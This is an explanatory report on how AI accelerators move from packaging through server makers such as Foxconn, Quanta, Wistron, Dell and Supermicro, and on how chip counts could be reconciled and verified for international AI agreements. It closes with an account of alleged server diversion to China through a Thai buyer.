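# AI server manufacturers and the counting of AI chips

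## From chip to server: where AI chips are counted

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known accelerators come from Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, that designs chips and hires other firms to make them. Because one accelerator does little on its own, manufacturers mount accelerators on boards, build the boards into servers and stack the servers in racks. A large data centre holds many thousands of accelerators.

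Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China. Some researchers want to go further, with international agreements under which governments would count accelerators or cap how many each country may hold. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such an agreement should track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, which makes each site harder to notice, and the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The basic tool is reconciliation, which means comparing the unit counts of two or more stages to see whether any units are missing.

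The supply chain is narrow mainly at its start, though, where a few plants turn silicon and memory into finished accelerators. Later stages involve many more sites. For Vera Rubin, the generation of systems that went into production in 2026, Nvidia's announcement counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries. Many of those presumably make parts such as cables and cooling equipment and never handle an accelerator, but the announcement also lists about twenty server makers, including Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Counting chips at this stage would require a number from each of them.

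### From package to rack

An Nvidia accelerator starts as a die, a small rectangle of circuitry cut from a silicon wafer. Nvidia gets its wafers from foundries such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, and buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A packaging plant then joins dies and memory into a single unit, the package, using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007, all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan in late 2025, so wafers from TSMC's Arizona factory would probably have to go there to be made into accelerators. The packaging company Amkor was building an alternative plant in Arizona, which will probably open in 2027 or 2028.

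The package is the first object that anyone can count as an accelerator. Testing comes next. Nvidia lists TSMC among its partners, along with SPIL and KYEC, two Taiwanese companies that package and test chips. Some units fail, and Nvidia (2026) includes the cost of failures at final test in its cost of sales. The number of packages built is therefore higher than the number fit for sale, and accurate records have to account for the difference.

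Contractors then mount the packages on boards. Nvidia uses Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet for this. In the older of two designs, each package sits on its own small board, called a module, and a larger baseboard carries eight modules. In the newer design, accelerators share a board with a general-purpose processor, and Nvidia calls the result a superchip. Part of this work has moved to the United States. Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* describes a Wistron plant in Texas that makes superchips and is scaling up to tens of thousands of boards a month. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, dates the start of mass production there to July 2026.

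The board goes into a server, and in the newest systems the server goes into a rack that works as one machine. The industry sorts this work by "level". *Server Manufacturing Levels*, a glossary by the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, puts a barebones server at L6, a complete server at L10, a cabled rack at L11 and a cluster of racks at L12, but notes that the exact scope varies between manufacturers. For example, TrendForce puts the Fort Worth plant's work at L6, although the plant's product is a board. Glenn K. Lockwood's *manufacturing level*, a note by a specialist in supercomputer hardware, identifies L10 more practically, as the stage at which the server starts up and runs an operating system.

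Dell does the later steps in the United States. Nvidia's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* describes a plant where workers slide server trays into racks and test them. Dell's team can build a rack, test it, ship it, test it again at the customer's site and hand it over within 24 hours. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said at the Fort Worth opening that a rack weighs two tons and costs $4 million. That works out to about $55,000 for each of its 72 accelerators, including the rest of the rack.

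### What counts as one

By the time an accelerator reaches a data centre, companies have handled it as part of several different objects:

| Object that changes hands | Accelerators in it |
| --- | --- |
| Package, or module | 1 |
| Vera Rubin superchip board | 2 |
| Vera Rubin compute tray | 4 |
| Baseboard, or the server built around it | 8 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 |

Nvidia's specification lists 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors per rack, and *Another Giant Leap*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes 18 compute trays with four packages in each. A company that reports "100 units shipped" could thus mean anything from 100 accelerators to 7,200, so two reports can disagree widely even if both are honest.

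Counting dies instead of packages can also cause confusion. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin accelerators each contain two large processor dies in one package. At its 2025 developer conference, Nvidia announced that from Rubin onwards it would name racks by the number of dies, so a rack much like the existing "NVL72" would be called "NVL144". HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, apologised on stage for the change. SemiAnalysis called it "Jensen math" and pointed out that the rack would still hold 72 packages. Glenn K. Lockwood records that Nvidia went back to "NVL72" at the CES trade show in January 2026. The name "NVL144" was even more confusing for another planned version of the rack, which SemiAnalysis described as having 144 smaller accelerators of another type beside the usual 72, or 216 packages in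 all.

If a seller counts dies and a buyer counts packages that each contain two dies, the buyer's count will be half the seller's even when the whole shipment has arrived. A buyer who really had lost half the shipment could blame the mismatch on the different units. An agreement therefore has to specify one unit. The package is the sensible choice because it is made at one stage and nobody can split it afterwards and sell the halves.

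Nvidia may also be starting to hand units over to server makers at a later stage of production. In 2025 the bank J.P. Morgan expected Nvidia to start shipping complete L10 trays with Vera Rubin. Server makers had previously designed much of the tray themselves. Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* called the information unofficial. According to TrendForce (2025), Wistron responded that it continued to handle the work and saw no major impact. By February 2026 SemiAnalysis was describing the whole rack as the unit of compute, with Nvidia taking more control of its design. If Nvidia does sell trays, its shipping records will cover one more step of the supply chain and count trays of four accelerators, though the same factories may well still do the assembly.

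### Who sells to whom

An original design manufacturer (ODM) designs and builds servers that another company sells under its own name, or that go straight to a cloud company. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are mainly ODMs. An original equipment manufacturer (OEM), such as Dell or Supermicro, sells servers under its own brand. The labels overlap. AMAX's *Server Manufacturing Levels Defined*, a blog post by a company that builds servers itself, gives Supermicro as an example of an ODM because it designs its own motherboards and cases. For counting, the useful distinction is whose name is on the sale, which makes Supermicro an OEM. A distributor buys finished servers in volume and sells them to resellers, which sell them to the end user, the organisation declared to run the servers.

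Between Nvidia and the end user there are four main routes:

- **Direct.** A cloud company or AI developer buys from Nvidia and has a contractor complete the build, or does it in-house.
- **Through an ODM.** The ODM buys the accelerators, builds servers to order and sells them to the cloud company.
- **Through an OEM.** The OEM buys the accelerators and sells branded servers to the end user.
- **Through distributors.** Servers pass from their maker to a distributor, often on to a reseller, and only then to the end user.

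Who owns the parts while a contractor works on them differs from deal to deal, which affects who has a record of them.

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales by route, so the shares have to be estimated from other breakdowns, such as sales by type of buyer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia had $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Of this, $60.1 billion, or 56%, came from "hyperscale" customers, meaning the big public clouds and consumer internet companies. These buyers are the most likely to use the direct and ODM routes. The other 44% came from AI cloud providers, industry and other enterprises, where OEMs and distributors matter more, though AI clouds also buy from ODMs.

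A company can move between the two groups. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) moved one company from the second group to the first because that company's business model had changed, and restated the earlier figures. Comparing the old and restated figures for the previous quarter shows that the move shifted about $5.2 billion, or 7% of data-centre revenue.

Another breakdown sorts Nvidia's revenue by the headquarters of its direct customers (those that buy from Nvidia itself). Customers based in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of $96.2 billion in the July quarter, or 28%. That is a rough upper limit on the share sold through ODMs, since the big ODMs are Taiwanese but so are brands such as Asus and Gigabyte. The Taiwanese share was 15% one quarter earlier. The hyperscale share of data-centre revenue hardly changed over the same two quarters (57%, then 55%), so Nvidia probably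 invoiced different companies while much the same buyers ended up with the machines.

*Chapter 19* of The Machine Behind AI, an online guide with no named author, gives the only figure found for ODM sales of servers in general. It puts ODMs' direct sales at $66.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 59.4% of the market. That implies a total market of about $112 billion, far more than Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $41.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025, so the figure probably covers servers of every kind. It only weakly supports the view that more than half of the hardware goes through ODMs.

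None of these sums is a count of accelerators. Networking equipment made up $31.4 billion of Nvidia's $193.7 billion in data-centre revenue in the year to January 2026, and prices differ by model and customer. The geographic breakdown of revenue is no better a guide. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), a note to the annual accounts, warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters location. Customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion of revenue in the July quarter, although Nvidia had said early in the year that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market. Some of that revenue will have come from graphics cards for PCs, and some may have come from Chinese-owned server makers building for buyers elsewhere.

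Nvidia attributes 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in that year to end customers in the United States and Europe. This figure is an estimate, as are all its figures for revenue from indirect customers, the companies that buy through someone else. Nvidia bases these estimates on purchase orders, product specifications, its own sales data and other sources. Applied to all $42.3 billion of Taiwanese revenue, the remaining 24% would come to at most about $10 billion of hardware for end customers elsewhere. Only the server makers, distributors and buyers could replace the estimate with a count.

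Nvidia's sales are concentrated enough that reports from a handful of companies would cover a large share of the trade. Three direct customers accounted for 54% of its revenue in the quarter to 26 April 2026. Nvidia does not name them, and the pattern is not stable, since it reported only one large direct customer, at 16%, in the following quarter.

### The balance at one site

What would such a company report? The simplest useful answer is a stock balance of the kind that any warehouse keeps. For one site over one period:

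$$\text{expected closing stock} = \text{opening stock} + \text{received} - \text{shipped} - \text{scrapped} - \text{returned}$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \text{expected closing stock} - \text{stock found}$$

Here "returned" means units that the site sends back to its supplier; units that customers send back count as "received". A positive discrepancy means that units are missing, and a negative one means that the site holds units it cannot account for. A negative discrepancy is also worth investigating, because the extra units are either missing from someone else's records or were never recorded.

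Suppose a server maker opens a quarter with 320 accelerators and receives 1,600 more. It ships 150 servers with eight accelerators each, or 1,200 in total, scraps 8 that failed in testing and returns 32 faulty ones. The expected closing stock is 320 + 1,600 − 1,200 − 8 − 32 = 680. An inspector finds 672, a discrepancy of 8, which is the number on one baseboard. The inspector may have missed a board on a test bench, or the board may have left in a server that nobody recorded. If a clerk had recorded the 150 servers as 150 accelerators, the expected stock would have been 1,730 and the discrepancy 1,058, even though no more units were missing.

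The least reliable entry in the balance is "shipped". If a plant can turn a rack around in 24 hours, nearly everything it handles in a quarter has left before an inspector arrives. The inspector counts the little that remains and relies on the site's own report for the rest.

Records from a second site help check the server maker's count. Suppose the plant that made the modules recorded shipping 1,640 to the server maker, which recorded receiving 1,600. The gap of 40, or five baseboards, may be a matter of timing, since a truck that left on the last evening of the quarter will show up in the next quarter's receipts. If the 40 never show up, one of the two records is wrong. The server maker's own balance would not reveal this. If the 40 modules arrived and left without being recorded, that balance would still show a discrepancy of 8, because it covers only modules entered in the books.

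The server maker can also do the reverse, recording the 40 as received and then as shipped to a customer who never gets them. The module plant's record and the server maker's balance then both look right, and only the customer's count can reveal the gap. The same is true of every later sale, down to the end user. Comparing stages therefore catches diversion (the movement of units to a user or place other than the declared and permitted one) only where somebody counts the units both before and after it happens.

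### Totals, serial numbers and checks

These figures are all totals, and a total can be correct even when chips are missing. A site that has lost eight new accelerators can put eight dead or outdated ones on the shelf, and a company with two warehouses can move the same servers from one to the other between inspections. Inspectors can catch both tricks with a list of serial numbers, which shows which units should be present. The list also identifies the 40 units that went missing between the two sites, so a repair request for one of them six months later would be evidence.

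Racks, trays and accelerators each have their own serial numbers, so someone must keep a list that links them and update it when a technician replaces a failed tray. Labels are easy to copy, so a serial number that the inspector reads electronically from the device is more reliable than one on a sticker. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer reporting totals, because a list that tracks each serial number to its buyer is nearly a customer list.

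A list of serial numbers from the company under scrutiny is still self-reporting, however detailed it is. In an independent check, someone without a stake in the answer looks at the hardware. Scher and Thiergart combine the two in their scheme, which first locates the chips through declarations and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeps them under watch with cameras or mechanisms on the chip itself. In the low-tech version, inspectors visit data centres and count the chips. American licences for limited sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China already require the chips to be inspected in the United States before they ship, though by late April 2026 Nvidia had earned no revenue from these sales.

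Comparing the buyer's and seller's reports is a moderately reliable check. A buyer does not want to pay for modules that did not arrive, and this conflict of interest keeps both companies' records fairly accurate. The conflict weakens if the two parties collude and disappears if they are the same party. Foxconn and Wistron assemble products for Nvidia and also build servers, so one corporate group may supply both the sender's and the receiver's figures for a handover.

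Four tests follow for any number that a server maker or distributor might give to an agreement:

1. **Is the number recorded?** The company has to keep a count of accelerators, in packages, and not just of invoices or racks.
2. **Is it true?** Records can be complete and false, through error or because someone wanted them so.
3. **Can an outsider check it?** That takes access to the site or the devices, or a second record from a company with no reason to agree.
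4. **Does it still hold after the sale?** A server maker can count what leaves its dock to the last unit. Once a reseller has moved the servers on, the maker may have neither the duty nor the means to find out where they are.

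## Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron: servers built to order for cloud companies

Contract manufacturers build most of the AI hardware that cloud companies buy, so an agreement would depend heavily on their numbers. Three Taiwanese companies, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, dominate the business. Foxconn is also Apple's top iPhone assembler, and Quanta also makes laptops.

*Robust training & agentic AI demand to drive power, thermal, & optical spec upgrades* (2026), a report by KGI, a broker that follows Taiwan's electronics industry, attributes 80–90% of demand for Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks to Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. KGI expects 65,000 to 70,000 of these racks to ship in 2026. Other assemblers would then build 6,500 to 14,000 racks, containing roughly 470,000 to 1 million accelerators. An agreement that covered only the three companies could miss all of these chips.

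Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* gives Foxconn a 55% share, rising to 60% in the second half of 2026, but doesn't make clear what the share is of. 聯合新聞網's *輝達Vera Rubin NVL72量產機櫃亮相 鴻海組裝、出貨微軟100%自動生產*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group United Daily News, reports Foxconn's own claim that it is heading towards 50% of the world market for AI servers. That market includes servers without Nvidia accelerators, so both figures could be right.

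The customers are becoming more varied. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) estimates that the five largest North American cloud companies bought about 70% of these racks in 2025 and will buy 60% in 2026, because companies such as Tesla and CoreWeave are buying more. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), from the research firm IDC, reports that branded sellers gained share from direct ODM sales in the first quarter of 2026. The two sales routes partly overlap, since KGI lists Dell, a branded seller, among the main customers for racks that the big three build.

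Racks are also only part of Nvidia's output, so a count of racks would miss eight-accelerator servers. 聯合新聞網 reported in October that the brand ASUS shipped these servers and 72-accelerator racks in a ratio of about 35 to 65 in the first half of 2026.

### Google's and Amazon's accelerators

Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, the TPU and Trainium respectively, and largely the same factories build them into servers. According to KGI, Foxconn and Quanta assemble Google's servers, while Wiwynn, a Wistron affiliate, assembles Amazon's. Wiwynn will also be the main builder of Meta's racks that use accelerators from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival.

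KGI expects 40,000 to 50,000 racks of Amazon's Trainium3 in 2026 and more than 70,000 racks of Google's eighth-generation TPU, though it is unclear which year the second figure refers to. If both refer to 2026, these racks would outnumber Nvidia's. KGI's figure for Trainium3 in 2025, 30,000 to 35,000 racks, looks doubtful and may include an earlier generation. *AWS ASIC servers enter mass production in 2Q26, lifting Taiwan ODM outlook* (Lee and Li, 2026) dates mass production of Amazon's servers to the second quarter of 2026.

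Anyone adding these racks to Nvidia's total would first need to convert the number of racks into a number of accelerators. But an agreement that listed the factories of Nvidia's partners would already include most of the companies that build for Google and Amazon, and the factories could report both kinds of rack in the same way.

### Where the plants are

The same few companies work in many countries, and the map changes every few months:

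- Taiwan is still the centre. Nvidia counts 25 factory sites there where components for Vera Rubin racks come together. Wistron builds its Vera Rubin servers mainly in Taiwan, 聯合新聞網 reported in August 2026, and may add the new model in Texas later.
- Texas has Wistron's Fort Worth plant. Pegatron, another Taiwanese ODM, began building racks of the previous generation, the GB300, in Texas in early 2026, according to Borecraft's *Pegatron and Wistron see AI server growth lasting past 2026* (2026), a blog post. Foxconn is building a factory in the state too.
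- Mexico is the site of another Foxconn factory for Nvidia servers, still under construction in November 2026 according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026).
- Malaysia has a Wiwynn plant in Johor that has assembled racks since 2023 and made motherboards since 2024. Supermicro's plant in the same state can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* reports, though many of those will be ordinary servers.
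- Vietnam is one of three places where Wistron is expanding, according to 中央社's *緯創第2季每股賺4.72元續創新高 擴大台美越布局* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency. Compal, a laptop maker that is moving into AI servers, also has a plant there.
- Thailand has a Quanta factory.
- Mainland China has factories belonging to several Taiwanese contract manufacturers. American export controls make it an unlikely place to put the best accelerators into servers for Western customers, but Chinese server makers assemble there too.

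Inspectors could visit all of these places, but they would need a current list. The list would have to come from the assemblers, because a company can add a production line inside an existing building without any sign on the outside. Inspectors could check the list against the addresses on suppliers' shipping records.

### What a factory records

AI servers are assembled too fast to count by eye. Nvidia says that robots assemble one Vera Rubin compute tray every minute. A line that ran all day at that pace would produce 1,440 trays, enough for 80 racks with 5,760 accelerators. However, such a line can hardly run without records, because the machines have to identify each part they handle.

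Large electronics factories generally use a manufacturing execution system, which is software that follows each unit from station to station. A typical sequence is:

1. Staff scan the serial numbers of incoming boards and compare them with the supplier's list.
2. Each station scans the unit before working on it, and the software stops a unit that skipped or failed the previous station.
3. When a worker or robot puts a board into a tray, the software stores the two serial numbers together. This is the parent-child record.
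4. The tray and later the whole rack go through tests, and the software files the results under their serial numbers.
5. Staff scan the finished rack as it leaves, and the shipping office prepares the invoice, packing list and customs papers.

For one Vera Rubin rack, the parent-child record links 72 accelerators to 36 boards, the boards to 18 trays, and the trays to the rack, for a total of 126 links. The most common source of unintentional errors is probably failing to update the record after a repair.

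The test logs can help find such errors. ASUS (2026) describes six layers of checks on the single trays and full racks it produces, including firmware checks, repeated power cycles, stress tests and Nvidia's diagnostic software. This kind of software can read an accelerator's serial number from the device itself, so a log that stores the number is evidence that the accelerator was physically in the rack and working.

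Factories need these records to be accurate so they can get paid, trace a bad batch and decide who pays for a failed part. The big ODMs could therefore very likely report unit counts from data they already hold, and those counts would probably be correct.

An outsider would find those counts harder to check, because the factory controls the database and someone with the right access could delete a rack from it. Shipping papers go outside the factory, but they are much less precise. A packing list may give the number of racks but not the number of accelerators, and customs declarations generally give value, weight and a tariff category that also covers ordinary computers. The best independent check would be to compare the factory's serial numbers with Nvidia's list of accelerators sent to that address, and then read the numbers from a sample of racks at the customer's data centre.

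### A board from one country in a rack from another

Suppose a company builds 1,800 compute trays in Taiwan, with 7,200 accelerators in total, and sends them to its own factory in Texas, which turns them into 100 racks for a cloud company. The national totals can be wrong even if both factories keep perfect records.

The easiest mistake is to count the accelerators twice. The factories in Taiwan and Texas each report shipping 7,200, so adding up shipments gives 14,400. If Dell buys the racks and resells them, including its sales brings the total to 21,600. Repairs add smaller errors. If 20 trays fail in Texas and go back to Taiwan for repair, the Taiwanese factory will have shipped 7,280 accelerators once it returns them, even though only 7,200 exist.

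The same accelerators can also drop out of the count:

- If 200 trays are in the air on the last day of the quarter, neither factory has them in stock, and 800 accelerators are missing from the total.
- If a cloud company owns the accelerators, the factory may report only its own property while the cloud company reports only what is running in its data centres.
- If one group owns both factories, the transfer between them cancels out in the group's accounts, and no sale appears until the rack leaves Texas.

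Government records help only in some places. Malaysia, for example, has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, so a permit application there gives officials a second figure.

An agreement could avoid most of these errors if each site reported receipts and shipments separately and each accelerator kept the same serial number in every report. An accelerator that appeared on three companies' shipping lists would then be counted only once, and one that left Taiwan but never reached Texas would be easy to spot.

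### Who owns the parts

ODMs have two ways to handle expensive parts. Under buy-and-sell, the ODM buys the accelerators and charges the customer for them as part of the server. With consigned parts, the customer buys the accelerators and has them delivered to the ODM, which charges mainly for its work and any parts it supplied.

The industry is moving towards consignment because AI servers tie up large sums of money. KGI (2026), a May note on Quanta, reports that Quanta's gross margin fell by 1.5 percentage points to 4.8% in the first quarter, mostly because of its growing share of AI servers. Quanta was renegotiating with several customers to switch servers with Nvidia-type accelerators to consignment. Morgan Stanley (2026) credits Foxconn with raising the subject first, and notes that Quanta expected some projects to switch in the second half of the year, though it was unclear how many.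 Lee's *Wistron eyes sales model shift as AI server volume squeezes margins* reports that Wistron was also considering a change.

The effect on the accounts is dramatic. stock-llm-wiki's *VR200 Vera Rubin NVL72 機櫃 BOM 全拆解與 ODM 供應鏈格局* (2026), which appears to be a machine-written digest of analysts' research, relays a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $4.0 million for a GB300 rack. Of this, $2.52 million is for the 72 accelerators, or $35,000 each, and $108,000 is for the ODM's own contribution. The $4.0 million matches the price that Jensen Huang gave in Fort Worth, but the breakdown is an outside estimate. For a factory that finishes 100 racks, it implies:

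| Arrangement | Accelerators handled | Accelerators the ODM buys | ODM's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy-and-sell | 7,200 | $252 million | about $400 million |
| Customer consigns only the accelerators | 7,200 | none | about $147 million |
| Customer consigns nearly everything | 7,200 | none | about $11 million |

With buy-and-sell, the accelerators are part of the ODM's inventory until it sells the servers, so its financial auditors have a reason to count them. Consigned accelerators belong on the customer's books even while they are in the ODM's warehouse. The ODM should still have a warehouse record of them, since the customer would demand compensation for any that disappeared. But if an agreement asked ODMs to report their "inventory", they might honestly leave out every consigned chip. The agreement would need to cover all accelerators on the premises, whoever owns them.

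Consignment may make the factory's count more reliable, because the cloud company has paid $252 million for parts it can't see and has good reason to compare what it sent with what came back. Consignment also means that Nvidia has sold the parts to one company and delivered them to another, so a report of Nvidia's sales by customer would place these accelerators at the cloud company months before they arrived.

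### What outsiders can work out

Even if nobody reported rack shipments, analysts could estimate them from suppliers, earnings calls and revenue. Comparing their estimates for the same period shows how precise this method is. Reportify's *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in November* (2025), a repost of a Morgan Stanley note, gives the bank's late-2025 forecast for the year.

TrendForce doesn't give a number of racks, but one can be estimated from its forecast of their value. It expects the racks to be worth more than $710 billion in 2027, up 214%, which implies about $226 billion in 2026. That would be about 57,000 GB300 racks at $4.0 million each. If 5,000 to 10,000 of the racks were Vera Rubin racks at $7.8 million each, a price TrendForce reports from other analysts, the total would be 47,000 to 52,000.

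| Nvidia racks | Source | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, 2025 | KGI | 25,000 |
| All, 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 27,300 |
| All, 2026 | KGI, English edition | 65,000–70,000 |
| All, 2026 | KGI, Chinese edition | 60,000–70,000 |
| All, 2026 | Calculated from TrendForce's values | 47,000–57,000 |
| Vera Rubin only, 2026 | KGI | 5,000–10,000 |
| Vera Rubin only, 2026 | Wccftech | 12,000 |

The two estimates for 2025 differ by 9%, or 2,300 racks holding about 166,000 accelerators. For 2026, the highest figure is about 50% above the lowest. That lowest figure deserves less weight because it combines one firm's total with other analysts' prices, and TrendForce may have assumed lower rack prices. For Vera Rubin alone, the highest figure is 2.4 times the lowest.

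The Chinese and English editions of the KGI report have the same date but give different rack figures. The Chinese edition, *訓練與代理型 AI 需求強勁將帶動電源、散熱、光通升級* (2026), gives 60,000 to 70,000 racks for 2026 and 65,000 to 70,000 Vera Rubin racks for 2027. The English edition has the two ranges the other way round, so somebody probably swapped them by mistake. The lower ends of the ranges differ by 5,000 racks, or 360,000 accelerators.

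Company reports leave a wide range of possible rack shipments. Foxconn doesn't publish numeric forecasts, and in November 2026 it told investors only that it expected "high double digit growth" in AI rack shipments in 2027. If it had built 30,000 racks in 2026, the difference between 60% and 90% growth would be 9,000 racks in 2027.

Revenue is more exact but harder to convert into racks. Morningstar's *Foxconn Maintains Strong Earnings Growth on Resilient AI, Tech Hardware Demand* (2026) puts Foxconn's third-quarter revenue at NT$3.016 trillion, and 聯合新聞網 gives cloud and networking products a 54% share of it. That share is about $50 billion at the Morningstar article's exchange rate of about NT$32.8 to the dollar, or the price of 12,400 GB300 racks. DIGITIMES's *緯創3Q26營收獲利雙創高 加碼擴充AI產能* (2026) reports that Wistron's revenue for the quarter doubled from a year earlier to about NT$1.15 trillion,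 the price of about 8,700 racks. The two amounts together equal the price of about 21,000 racks, more than the 16,000 to 17,500 that KGI's annual forecast implies for the whole industry in an average quarter.

Foxconn's figure also includes network equipment and servers with Google's accelerators, and Wistron's covers its entire business, so the calculation gives an upper limit for Nvidia racks that the two companies bought and resold. Consigned racks could push the true number above it. For Quanta, *AI server boom, hyperscaler demand to drive sharp revenue inflection for Quanta* (Sharma, 2026) cites a consensus forecast of NT$2.5 trillion in AI server revenue for 2026. That is about $76 billion, or the revenue from 19,000 GB300 racks, which would be a plausible 27–29% of KGI's total. But Vera Rubin racks would lower the count, since each brings in as much revenue as two GB300 racks, and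 consigned racks would raise it, since they add almost no revenue.

Prices also depend on who buys the memory. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack assumes that Nvidia buys the memory and resells it. If the cloud company buys it directly, the price falls to about $6.7 million for a rack with the same 72 accelerators. Outsiders can therefore use revenue to catch a company that reports only half its output, but not one that leaves out a few thousand accelerators.

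### Does Nvidia now supply finished trays?

J.P. Morgan forecast that Nvidia would ship complete Vera Rubin trays, but public evidence suggests this has not literally happened. Contractors still build the trays, though Nvidia controls the design much more tightly than before.

Reports conflicted from the start over who would build Nvidia's Vera Rubin compute trays. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia would take over tray production, and added that Nvidia had supplied partly integrated hardware before. 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, described the plan as a blueprint that Taiwanese manufacturers would still build from. It reported that Nvidia would define and test up to 80% of the system in advance, cutting development from 9–12 months to about 90 days. In March 2026, before mass production, Wang reported in *Vera Rubin compute tray design unfinalized as Nvidia pushes supply diversification*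 that Nvidia was trying to spread the work among more suppliers.

Later events fit the blueprint version better. Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys assembled the first production Vera Rubin rack, which went to Microsoft. The Morgan Stanley breakdown still includes $32,400 per rack for the ODM's work on compute trays, or $1,800 a tray. IT-Online's *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026) reports that in October, Nvidia gave its rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, so that more companies could build them. ASUS advertises its own automated production of trays and racks.

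Even if Nvidia owns some of these trays, contractors still assemble them in their own factories, and the new design seems to concentrate that work in fewer companies, at least for now. According to the machine-written digest, SemiAnalysis found that only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron could run automated assembly of Vera Rubin trays independently. Far more companies can put finished trays into racks, which is mainly what Wiwynn does. If this is right, inspectors could count most Vera Rubin accelerators at a few companies' tray lines, then check that count against the racks.

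That advantage may not last. ASUS's announcement suggests that a fourth company has joined, and 聯合新聞網 reported in October that Compal plans to move from boards to trays and racks in 2027. The open designs should make it easier for others to follow.

From early 2027, Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Pegatron and other partners will also install complete racks in containers before delivery, according to Nvidia's announcement of the DSX POD design. Customers can then start using them as little as 14 days after delivery to a prepared site, instead of six months. A container might arrive holding hundreds of accelerators with their cabling and cooling already installed. An inspector at the site could no longer watch the racks come off a truck one at a time, and would have to open the container or read the serial numbers over the network.

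## Supermicro and the Thai buyer: servers checked but not there

The fullest public account of how a server maker's own checks can fail comes from a criminal case in New York. On 19 March 2026 a federal court unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia accelerators to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

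Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. No trial has tested the evidence, so most of the details are still allegations.

### What Supermicro sold

According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the buyer, which prosecutors call "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

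Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought, and the Justice Department has not said how much of that was diverted in total.

*US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (Hawkins and Lindberg, Bloomberg, May 2026) identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said the Chinese group Alibaba was one of several final customers. Alibaba denies any involvement, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. OBON was behind the creation of Siam AI, Thailand's national AI cloud company, and one source said Siam AI got some of its servers from OBON. If so, some of what OBON bought may have stayed in Thailand.

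Selling the servers to a Thai company needed no licence. The United States had planned to require licences for exports to Thailand from 13 May 2025, but the Trump administration scrapped the rule before it took effect. Sending the servers on to China did need a licence, and neither Supermicro nor the defendants had one. No official had to assess the buyer in advance, so Supermicro's own checks were probably the main safeguard.

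Nobody disputes that the servers left Supermicro. The dispute is over where they were afterwards. The prosecution's case depends on the servers having left, and Supermicro's internal investigation found no reason to doubt the company's accounts. Hawkins and Lindberg provide some outside support, citing records in which OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Supermicro paused shipments to Company-1, and climbed again in April and May 2025. These records are too coarse to confirm the number of accelerators, and they don't track the servers after they entered Thailand.

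### Three holds and two staged inspections

In October 2024, Supermicro's export compliance staff noticed how fast sales to Company-1 were growing, paused shipments and ordered an audit. The buyer had become Supermicro's 11th-ranked customer, with revenue of about $100 million. Hawkins and Lindberg give that figure for the quarter to June 2024, while Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (2026) gives it for the whole fiscal year.

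Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor on Supermicro's payroll to inspect the servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, adds that he worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits. He also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers. The summary gives no server count for this audit.

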